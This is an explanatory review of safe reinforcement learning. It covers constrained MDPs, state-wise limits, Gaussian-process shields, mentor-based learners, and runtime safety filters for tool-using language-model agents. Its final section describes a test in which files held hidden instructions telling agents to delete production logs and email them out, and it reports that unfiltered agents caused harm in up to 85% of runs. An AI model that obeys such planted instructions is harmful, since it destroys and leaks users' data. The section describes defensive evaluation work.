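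The same argument applies to any system that has at least a fixed chance p > 0 of leaving the set at every step, whatever the input. The chance of staying in the set for T steps is at most (1 − p)ᵀ, so the system eventually leaves with probability one, even if it always satisfies its input constraint.

A longer corridor delays this. If the corridor is 10 metres long, a jolt from the middle pushes the cart out about once in 1.7 million steps, so the same ideal controller would fail in 0.06% of runs of 1,000 steps. This corridor therefore allows probable safety but not almost sure safety.

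For the argument to hold, the chance of leaving must also stay above a fixed minimum. If the only constraint is the wall, the cart can back away forever, and each jolt becomes less likely to reach the wall. A cart that starts 10 metres away and retreats at 1 metre per second has less than a one in 400 million chance of ever hitting the wall, but it will never do anything useful near it.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) allows for unbounded noise and therefore defines viability over a finite horizon. A state is viable if some policy keeps the system safe from there for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, whereas the ordinary viability kernel guarantees that the system can be kept safe forever. If δ = 0.01 and the system goes through ten such stretches in a row, with a new 1% risk in each, the chance of staying safe throughout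 is about 90%.

### From one step to a whole run

If each step independently has a 0.001 chance of violating a constraint, the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

If the steps are not independent, the chance that a run contains a violation can be very different. Suppose one cart in a thousand has a faulty sensor and spends its whole run in forbidden states, while the others never violate the constraint. The chance of a violation at any given step is still 0.001, but only 0.1% of runs contain one. A per-step probability is therefore of little use for judging whole runs unless the engineer also knows how violations cluster.

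The chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances at each step, however violations at different steps are related (the union bound). Keeping the risk at each step below 0.001% is therefore enough to keep the risk over 1,000 steps below 1%.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Most research on safe reinforcement learning aims for average safety. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a learning problem, consisting of states, inputs, rewards and dynamics in which the next state depends only on the present state and input. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for each step and a budget. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

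maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ B

where J_r is the expected total reward and J_c is the expected total cost, both usually discounted. Costs add up over time just as rewards do, so a learner can estimate them with the same methods. One common approach, called Lagrangian, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises the weight λ when the cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under budget.

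An average limit suits costs that are acceptable in moderation. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives the examples of wear and tear and of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. Such a limit suits collisions much less well. A budget of 0.1 expected violations per episode allows an average of 100 violations in 1,000 episodes, which could be spread over 100 episodes or all occur in one. A policy can meet the budget and still crash in the next run, because safe runs offset the unsafe one in the average. The paper mentions a typical budget of 25 on Safety Gymnasium, which a policy could satisfy while violating the constraint in every episode.

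Discounting further weakens a guarantee on expected cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the expected cost. If an episode ends at its first violation, a policy that crashes at step 500 in every episode is well within a budget of 0.1.

Averaging a safety margin instead of a count is no better. If half of all runs stop 3 metres short of the wall and the other half would end 1 metre beyond it, the average margin is 1 metre. Berkenkamp warns that a system can satisfy a constraint on the average and still violate safety frequently. One stricter measure is the conditional value at risk, the average over only the worst share of runs. If one run in 100 has a penalty of 10 and the others have none, the overall average penalty is 0.1, but the average over the worst five runs is 2.

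### Limiting the worst step

The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a stricter problem in which the cost of every step must stay below a limit. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (SCPO), Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to approach this by limiting the highest cost in a run instead of the total.

Ordinary learning methods work with sums, so SCPO rewrites the maximum cost as a sum. It stores the highest cost so far, M, as an extra state variable, and at each step it counts only the increase, max(C − M, 0), where C is the new cost. If the costs of five steps are 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3, the increases are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 5. The learner must keep the expected sum of these increases below a limit w.

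Limiting the expected maximum cost is useful when the cost measures how serious a violation is. Suppose the cost is the cart's depth, in metres, inside a buffer zone in front of the wall. A total of 10 could mean ten steps at a depth of 1 metre or one step at 10 metres, and only the maximum distinguishes them. If every violation costs 1, the maximum is 1 in a run with any violation and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that a run contains a violation. The same numerical limit on the expected undiscounted total is then at least as strict, because the total is never smaller than the maximum.

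SCPO's guarantee is still an average. With w = 1, half of all runs could intrude by 2 metres. Zhao and colleagues prove that every update of the idealized algorithm respects the limit, but the proof needs a safety margin that grows with the length of the run:

2(H + 1) · ε · √(κ/2)

H + 1 is the number of steps, ε is the largest expected change in future charges from letting the new policy choose one input, and κ is the permitted change in the policy, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. With 1,000 steps, ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the margin is about 14, far above a limit of 1. The software only approximates this update. Zhao and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods on simulated robots, but they write that nobody can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

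Two related methods seek stronger guarantees. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to satisfy the limits with high probability instead of on average. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) aims for no violations during training by projecting unsafe inputs onto a safe set. It also constrains the "imaginary" violations that the projection prevented, so that the policy learns to stay safe without it. However, the safe set again requires some knowledge of the dynamics.

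### Setting the budget to zero

A zero budget gives almost sure safety, but Wagner and colleagues explain why standard CMDP methods work badly with B = 0. In a Lagrangian method, the measured cost can never be below a budget of zero, so λ can only rise. The learner behaves unsafely if λ starts too low and stays too cautious if λ becomes too high.

When constrained policy optimization (CPO) cannot find a policy near the current one that satisfies the constraint, it ignores the reward and reduces the violation as fast as possible. For a cart that brakes too late, the fastest way to reduce collisions may be to stay away from the wall. The cart then never learns to brake in time, although that would also be safe and would earn more reward.

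SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the greatest cost reduction available near the current policy, and it uses the remaining choice of updates to increase reward. If β is below 1 and there are finitely many states and inputs, the idealized method converges to the lowest possible cost and to the highest reward among policies with that cost.

Wagner and colleagues tested a practical version with β = 0.75 on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. They trained for 20 million steps and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table shows results for a simulated car that must reach goals among hazards. The safe reward counts any episode with a violation as zero.

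| Method | Episodes without violations | Safe reward | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 1.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 45% | 1.2 | 54 |
| CPO | 82% | −0.73 | 13 |
| FOCOPS | 27% | 1.6 | 86 |

SB-TRPO achieves a reasonable compromise, but its share of safe episodes ranged from 66% to 100% across the seven tasks. Where a third of episodes contained violations, those episodes had an average cost of roughly 50. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, and they recommend adding safeguards when the policy is deployed. Relaxing the budget to 15 for the other methods made them less safe, with little or no gain in reward on the easier tasks.

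These figures describe policies near the end of training. Wagner and colleagues assume training takes place in a simulator or controlled environment, and they leave safe exploration out of scope.

### Shielding with a learned model

A filter can give a probable guarantee for each run if its model is good enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines the backup-policy filter described earlier with dynamics learned from data. The engineer supplies a simple backup controller and a small set of states within which that controller keeps the system.

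As before, the filter checks one step of the learner followed by N steps of the backup controller, but the Gaussian process predicts a region of likely states for each step instead of a single state. The learner may act only if all these regions lie inside the permitted set and the last one lies inside the backup controller's set.

If each check has an error tolerance of 0.0001, the union bound guarantees that a run of 1,000 steps stays safe with probability at least 90%. Calculating the clouds directly also avoids a great deal of simulation. A filter that relied on random samples would need about 46,000 samples without a violation, at every decision, to show with 99% confidence that a risk is below 0.0001.

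The guarantee assumes that the model is well-calibrated, which itself holds only with some probability. It also requires a known bound on the disturbances and a backup controller that keeps the system in its set whatever the noise. The controller cannot strictly meet this condition if sensor errors are Gaussian, because a long enough series of bad readings could make it push the system out. The clouds must also be close to Gaussian, but on one obstacle-avoidance task they failed a normality test at 13 of 21 predicted steps. Goodall and Belardinelli consider the approximation adequate, but a tolerance of 0.0001 depends on the far tails of the distribution, where small departures from a Gaussian matter most.

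By the end of training, Goodall and Belardinelli's method had a measured safety probability of 1.000 on all ten simulated tasks. CPO ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, and PPO-Lagrangian fell to zero on several tasks. Early in training, however, their learner violated constraints because its model was not yet well calibrated, so the method provides safe exploration only after an initial period that may be unsafe.

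On the most complex task, a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the filter intervened at every step. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright, but only because the backup controller was always running. That controller worked in such a small set of states that the learner's own actions were never used.

### The safety paradox

Learners that estimate safety from experience have a further problem. As Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, which makes it harder to estimate which states are unsafe. A learner with sparse rewards does not have this problem, because it finds more rewards as it improves. Input constraints also avoid it, because they require no estimation.

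Their analysis uses the function

F(x) = E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from state x to the first violation. With γ = 0.97, F is 0.74 if the violation always comes after 10 steps, 0.05 if it comes after 100, and 0 if it never comes. The learner estimates F by averaging over K runs. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| · σ / √K + (ln γ)² · σ² / γ^μ

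Yang, Teh and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a safer policy has a larger σ in states from which it will eventually violate the constraint. The safer policy also takes longer to reach a violation, which makes μ larger, so both terms of the bound grow.

They illustrate this with a random walk in which a violation lies 10 steps to the right. A policy that steps right 90% of the time reaches it in 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. A safer policy that steps right 60% of the time takes 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 35. In 1,000 steps, the learner sees about 80 violations under the first policy and about 20 under the second.

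For 100 runs and γ = 0.97, the error bound rises from 2% to 521%. This bound is very loose. The actual standard error, calculated exactly for this walk, rises only from 0.8% to 6%. That is still a large increase, but it does not show that the policy must become less safe again. The evidence that this happens comes from experiments, in which a learner without the remedy kept having bursts of violations late in training.

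The remedy is a second policy trained to violate the constraint. It maximizes its own version of F while staying fairly close to the main policy. When the learner classifies more than 95% of recent states as safe, the second policy collects half the data. The algorithm then reweights these samples because the main policy would have visited different states.

Yang, Teh and colleagues tested this on 14 Safety Gymnasium tasks. In most of them, the second policy increased the share of violating samples about tenfold. In a task where a simulated robot must reach goals among hazards, the average number of violating steps per episode fell from 0.61 to 0.09, while the reward fell by less than 3%. Using the second policy too often made the results worse, probably because its data differed too much from what the main policy would encounter.

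The second policy deliberately drives through hazards, which makes the final policy safer but training more dangerous. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine. Yang, Teh and colleagues say that their method is for simulators and offers no safety guarantee during training. For learning on a real system, they suggest combining it with methods that allow violations in a model but not in the environment.

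Eisele and colleagues use a learned model in this way, although they do not present it as an answer to the paradox. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, trains a safety filter entirely inside the model, where crashes do no harm. The filter learns to avoid both failures and situations in which the model is uncertain. Many simulated runs start from states in earlier failed runs, so failures remain common in the filter's training data even when they become rare in the environment. The algorithm also favours starting states from successful runs. When Eisele and colleagues removed both preferences, more failures occurred.

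In tests on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole while moving to a goal, and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold on each task compared with three other methods. On the cart task, none of the ten training runs had more than one failure. These counts exclude any failures while the initial data was being collected. The filter protects the system only where the learned model is accurate.

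## Unknown environments with irreversible states

The methods described earlier for unknown dynamics start from a known safe point and assume a limit on how abruptly the dynamics can change. A learner that has neither, and cannot leave some states once it enters them, may have no way to stay safe.

### Two doors

A robot stands in front of two identical doors. One leads to a charging station and the other to a shaft that the robot cannot climb out of. The robot has two inputs, "left" and "right", and both are admissible. The state constraint is to stay out of the shaft.

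The robot's state is in the viability kernel, because one of the inputs keeps it out of the shaft forever. The safe action set therefore contains exactly one input, but the robot cannot tell which, because everything it has observed would have been the same whichever side the shaft was on. Suppose its policy chooses left with probability p. The robot falls in with probability p if the shaft is on the left and 1 − p if it is on the right. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so no policy can guarantee a better than even chance of avoiding the shaft.

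A designer could allow only policies that always choose left. The robot would certainly obey this input constraint, but it would avoid the shaft only if the shaft were on the right. If it had to pass ten such pairs of doors, each arranged by a coin flip, its chance of avoiding every shaft would be 1 in 1,024.

A third input, "wait", would give the robot a known safe starting point. It could then satisfy the state constraint forever, but only by never reaching the charging station. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar choice between two inputs the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried input might be the best one or might be disastrous, so the learner can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

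### The island

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of test environments on grids of at most 10 × 10 cells. In one, a robot has to reach a goal on an island, moving one cell left, right, up or down at each step. It is supposed to stay out of the water throughout learning, because entering it breaks the robot and ends the episode.

In every state, the robot receives its Manhattan distance from the water, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the nearest water cell. One move can change this distance by at most 1, so every move is safe at a distance of 2 or more, whatever the map looks like. At a distance of 1, some neighbouring cell is water, but the robot can go back the way it came. A robot that starts at least two cells from the water can explore by this rule without entering it, although it would turn back at a narrow causeway.

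The robot at the doors has no such reading. If a meter showed its distance from the shaft, it could take one step to the left and see whether the number rose or fell. The reading would help because it changes gradually and the robot can undo a step. Distance alone would be enough only because the robot stops after each move, whereas the cart needs to know its speed as well as its distance from the wall.

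Leike and colleagues tested A2C and Rainbow, two then-recent algorithms. They trained each for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither had a way to use the distance reading. The results show how learners without a safety mechanism behaved in 2017 rather than how hard the task is, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

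### Learners that must try everything

Proofs that a learning algorithm will eventually act optimally often assume ergodicity, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so the learner can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied what happens without this assumption.

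Their learner never restarts. At each step it chooses an input and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including one whose rules change over time. Let V be the expected discounted future reward of the learner's policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. The learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

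V* − V → 0 with probability 1

This definition compares the learner with the best policy from where it is now, not from where it started. A robot at the bottom of the shaft counts as optimal because nothing it could do there would be better.

The theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, V never approaches 1, so the learner never settles into near-maximal rewards. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this the "No Heaven" assumption. They prove that, with probability 1, any event then either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. If the event is the learner's destruction, the learner eventually either is destroyed or becomes "incapacitated", meaning so limited that it could no longer destroy itself.

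The proof has two steps. The first shows that the learner must try every course of action infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it pulls a lever 50 times and then never again. Another environment could match the true one exactly until the 51st pull and then give maximal rewards forever. The learner's observations would be the same in both, so it would stop after 50 pulls there too. It would keep missing a value of 1, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

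The second step uses the same arithmetic as the unbounded noise case. If a course of action destroys the learner with probability at least ε > 0 each time, repeating it forever makes destruction certain.

The argument depends mostly on the demand for optimality in every computable environment, which forces the learner to consider that a lever might pay off only on the 51st pull, or on the millionth. A coauthor of the paper wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

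A learner that weighs such possibilities by their probability can stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one input always gives a reward of 1/2, and another may start giving 1 at some unknown time. The learner begins with a 50% credence that this will never happen. If it tries the second input at step 100 and gets nothing, its credence rises to 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the familiar input, so the learner stops trying and may miss the best policy. The safe exploration methods described earlier can also miss it, because they look only for the best policy they can reach safely.

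### Asking a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose a learner called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human operator, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that, in the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. Once an agent entered a trap, it received a reward of −30 at every step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee let the mentor act in about 7% of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. But Mentee is safe only while exploring, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that it could still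 enter a trap while acting on its own estimates.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make avoiding catastrophe the objective. At each step, μ(x, u) is the probability that input u avoids catastrophe in situation x. The learner never observes μ and learns only what the mentor would do when it asks. To apply the answers elsewhere, it needs an assumption about similarity, which they call local generalization:

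|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · |x − x′|

Here m(x) is the mentor's choice in situation x. If the mentor has already chosen an input in a similar situation x′, using it in x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a suitable description of the spots has to place them far apart.

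Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, a learner whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. They divide the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two inputs is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is which in one section does not help in the others. With 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong input carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. But a learner that asks 100 questions has to guess in at least 9,900 sections, and over a million steps its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

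Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too complex. For some of these classes, the situations must also be spread out, not concentrated on a few points chosen by an adversary. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an input. The learner applies it if the mentor chose the same input in an earlier situation within a distance ε, and otherwise asks the mentor. The learner also asks at random occasionally, to train the algorithm. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the added risk of each mistake to Lε. Over time, fewer situations are far from all the earlier ones, so the learner asks less often.

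The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to tasks where the learner must also earn reward. Regret is the difference between the mentor's expected total reward and the learner's, when both start from the same state. If the mentor reaches the charging station and the learner falls into the shaft, the learner's regret keeps growing, although it would count as asymptotically optimal. Over T steps, the bounds grow as

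regret: L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ)

questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ])

where n is the number of variables that describe a situation, d measures the complexity of the policy class, σ measures how spread out the situations are, and D is the largest distance between any two situations the learner encounters. The exponent is below 1, so regret per step and the share of steps with a question both tend to zero.

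Questions can become less frequent very slowly. Ignoring its other factors, the bound for a million steps allows questions in 3% of steps if one variable describes the situation, but in 53% if there are ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires exact distances between situations, full knowledge of the present state and a known policy class.

At the doors, this learner would ask the mentor which one to take and follow the answer. At a later pair that looked the same, it would repeat that choice without asking. If the shaft were now behind the other door, the learner would fall in, because the assumption about similarity was false. Asking for help removes the need for a known safe start, but the learner still needs a way of describing situations so that those that look alike can be handled safely in the same way.

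*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a learner that does not use distances between situations. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner treats a large negative reward, −L, as possible. After a long period of good rewards, it could gain little by trying something new but could lose a lot. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. It also does so at random times, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for stretches that gradually lengthen.

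This learner provably performs about as well as its best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Its own policy also provably never causes a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has caused it, where "simple" means that a short program can recognize the event. These guarantees are strong for such general environments, but no computer could run this idealized learner exactly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the random handovers alone would leave a mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and 4% after a trillion.

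A mentor may be unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but can abstain in unfamiliar situations. Abstaining suits the robot that can wait in front of the doors, but not a car moving at speed.

### Permitted calls and lost data

Language-model agents act on other software through tool calls, such as reading a file or issuing a refund. A fixed list of permitted calls is an input constraint, and a programmer can enforce it without knowing what the calls do. "No data is lost" is a state constraint, and whether deleting a file violates it depends on whether a copy exists. Without a copy, the deletion may be irreversible. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls against formal rules. It distinguishes whether a call is well-formed from whether it is permitted, which can depend on the state of the software, earlier actions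 and prior authorization.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies control theory to this problem. It treats the language model as an unknown controller and reduces the state to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has confirmation for a change. For each combination of facts, a filter lists the permitted tool calls, much like a safe action set. The list always includes a call that stops the task and hands control to a human.

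From logs of earlier runs, they calculate an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm within k calls:

Vₖ(s) = max over a in D(s) and q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

D(s) is the set of calls permitted in state s, and C(s, a) is the set of outcome probabilities for call a that are consistent with the logs. V is 1 in a harmful state and 0 once the task has stopped. The bound holds with a chosen confidence for every agent behind the filter, so an engineer can replace the language model without recalculating the bound.

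The engineer must know in advance which outcomes each call can have, but doesn't need to know how likely each one is. If a call is missing from the logs, the calculation assumes the worst of these outcomes. At the two doors, such a filter would block both inputs and stop.

Baheri and Wei tested the method in a simulated file system where harm took more than one call, such as changing permissions in a production directory before getting confirmation and then deleting something there. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a careful scripted agent and contained no harm. A filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact forbade nothing, and an adversary caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter forbade 4.2% of the combinations of state and call, and the adversary never succeeded. Forbidding every call seen fewer than ten times in a given state was also safe, but it forbade 80% of the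 combinations.

Seven agents then ran behind the filter: the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two settings each. Each agent completed 150 runs, 39 of which included a file with hidden instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. Harm occurred in up to 85% of an agent's runs without the filter and in none of the 1,050 runs with it. The largest model completed its task as often with the filter as without it. A smaller model's completion rate rose from 3% to 39%, because after a blocked call it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

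The guarantee requires the yes-or-no facts to capture everything relevant about the past. If the outcome probabilities can differ by a total of η between histories that the filter cannot distinguish, the bound on harm over T calls rises by up to Tη/2. With ten calls and η = 0.01, this is 5 percentage points, as much as the entire risk budget in the file-system test. Statistical tests on the logs can reveal a missing fact but cannot rule one out.

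Baheri and Wei also assume that stopping is always safe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that this is not true of every agent. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to act can cause the crash. They therefore train a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a better one, and they define failure by its outcome, such as a collision or an overspent budget, rather than by the agent's text.

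In a shopping task, the agent had to get a cart's total below $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. Every removal was permitted, but removing cheap items first could make it impossible to meet the budget. The guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the small model it was trained from. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few to compare these methods reliably.

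In a simulated driving task, the guardrail steered from text descriptions of the road and reached the goal safely in 77% of runs. It failed in 19%, so it offers no guarantee. Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor trained only to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. Like the one-step check on the cart, it often intervened too late for recovery. Their own guardrail learns from longer sequences of actions, but this requires a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of those actions, which they say is still an open challenge for many tasks such agents perform.
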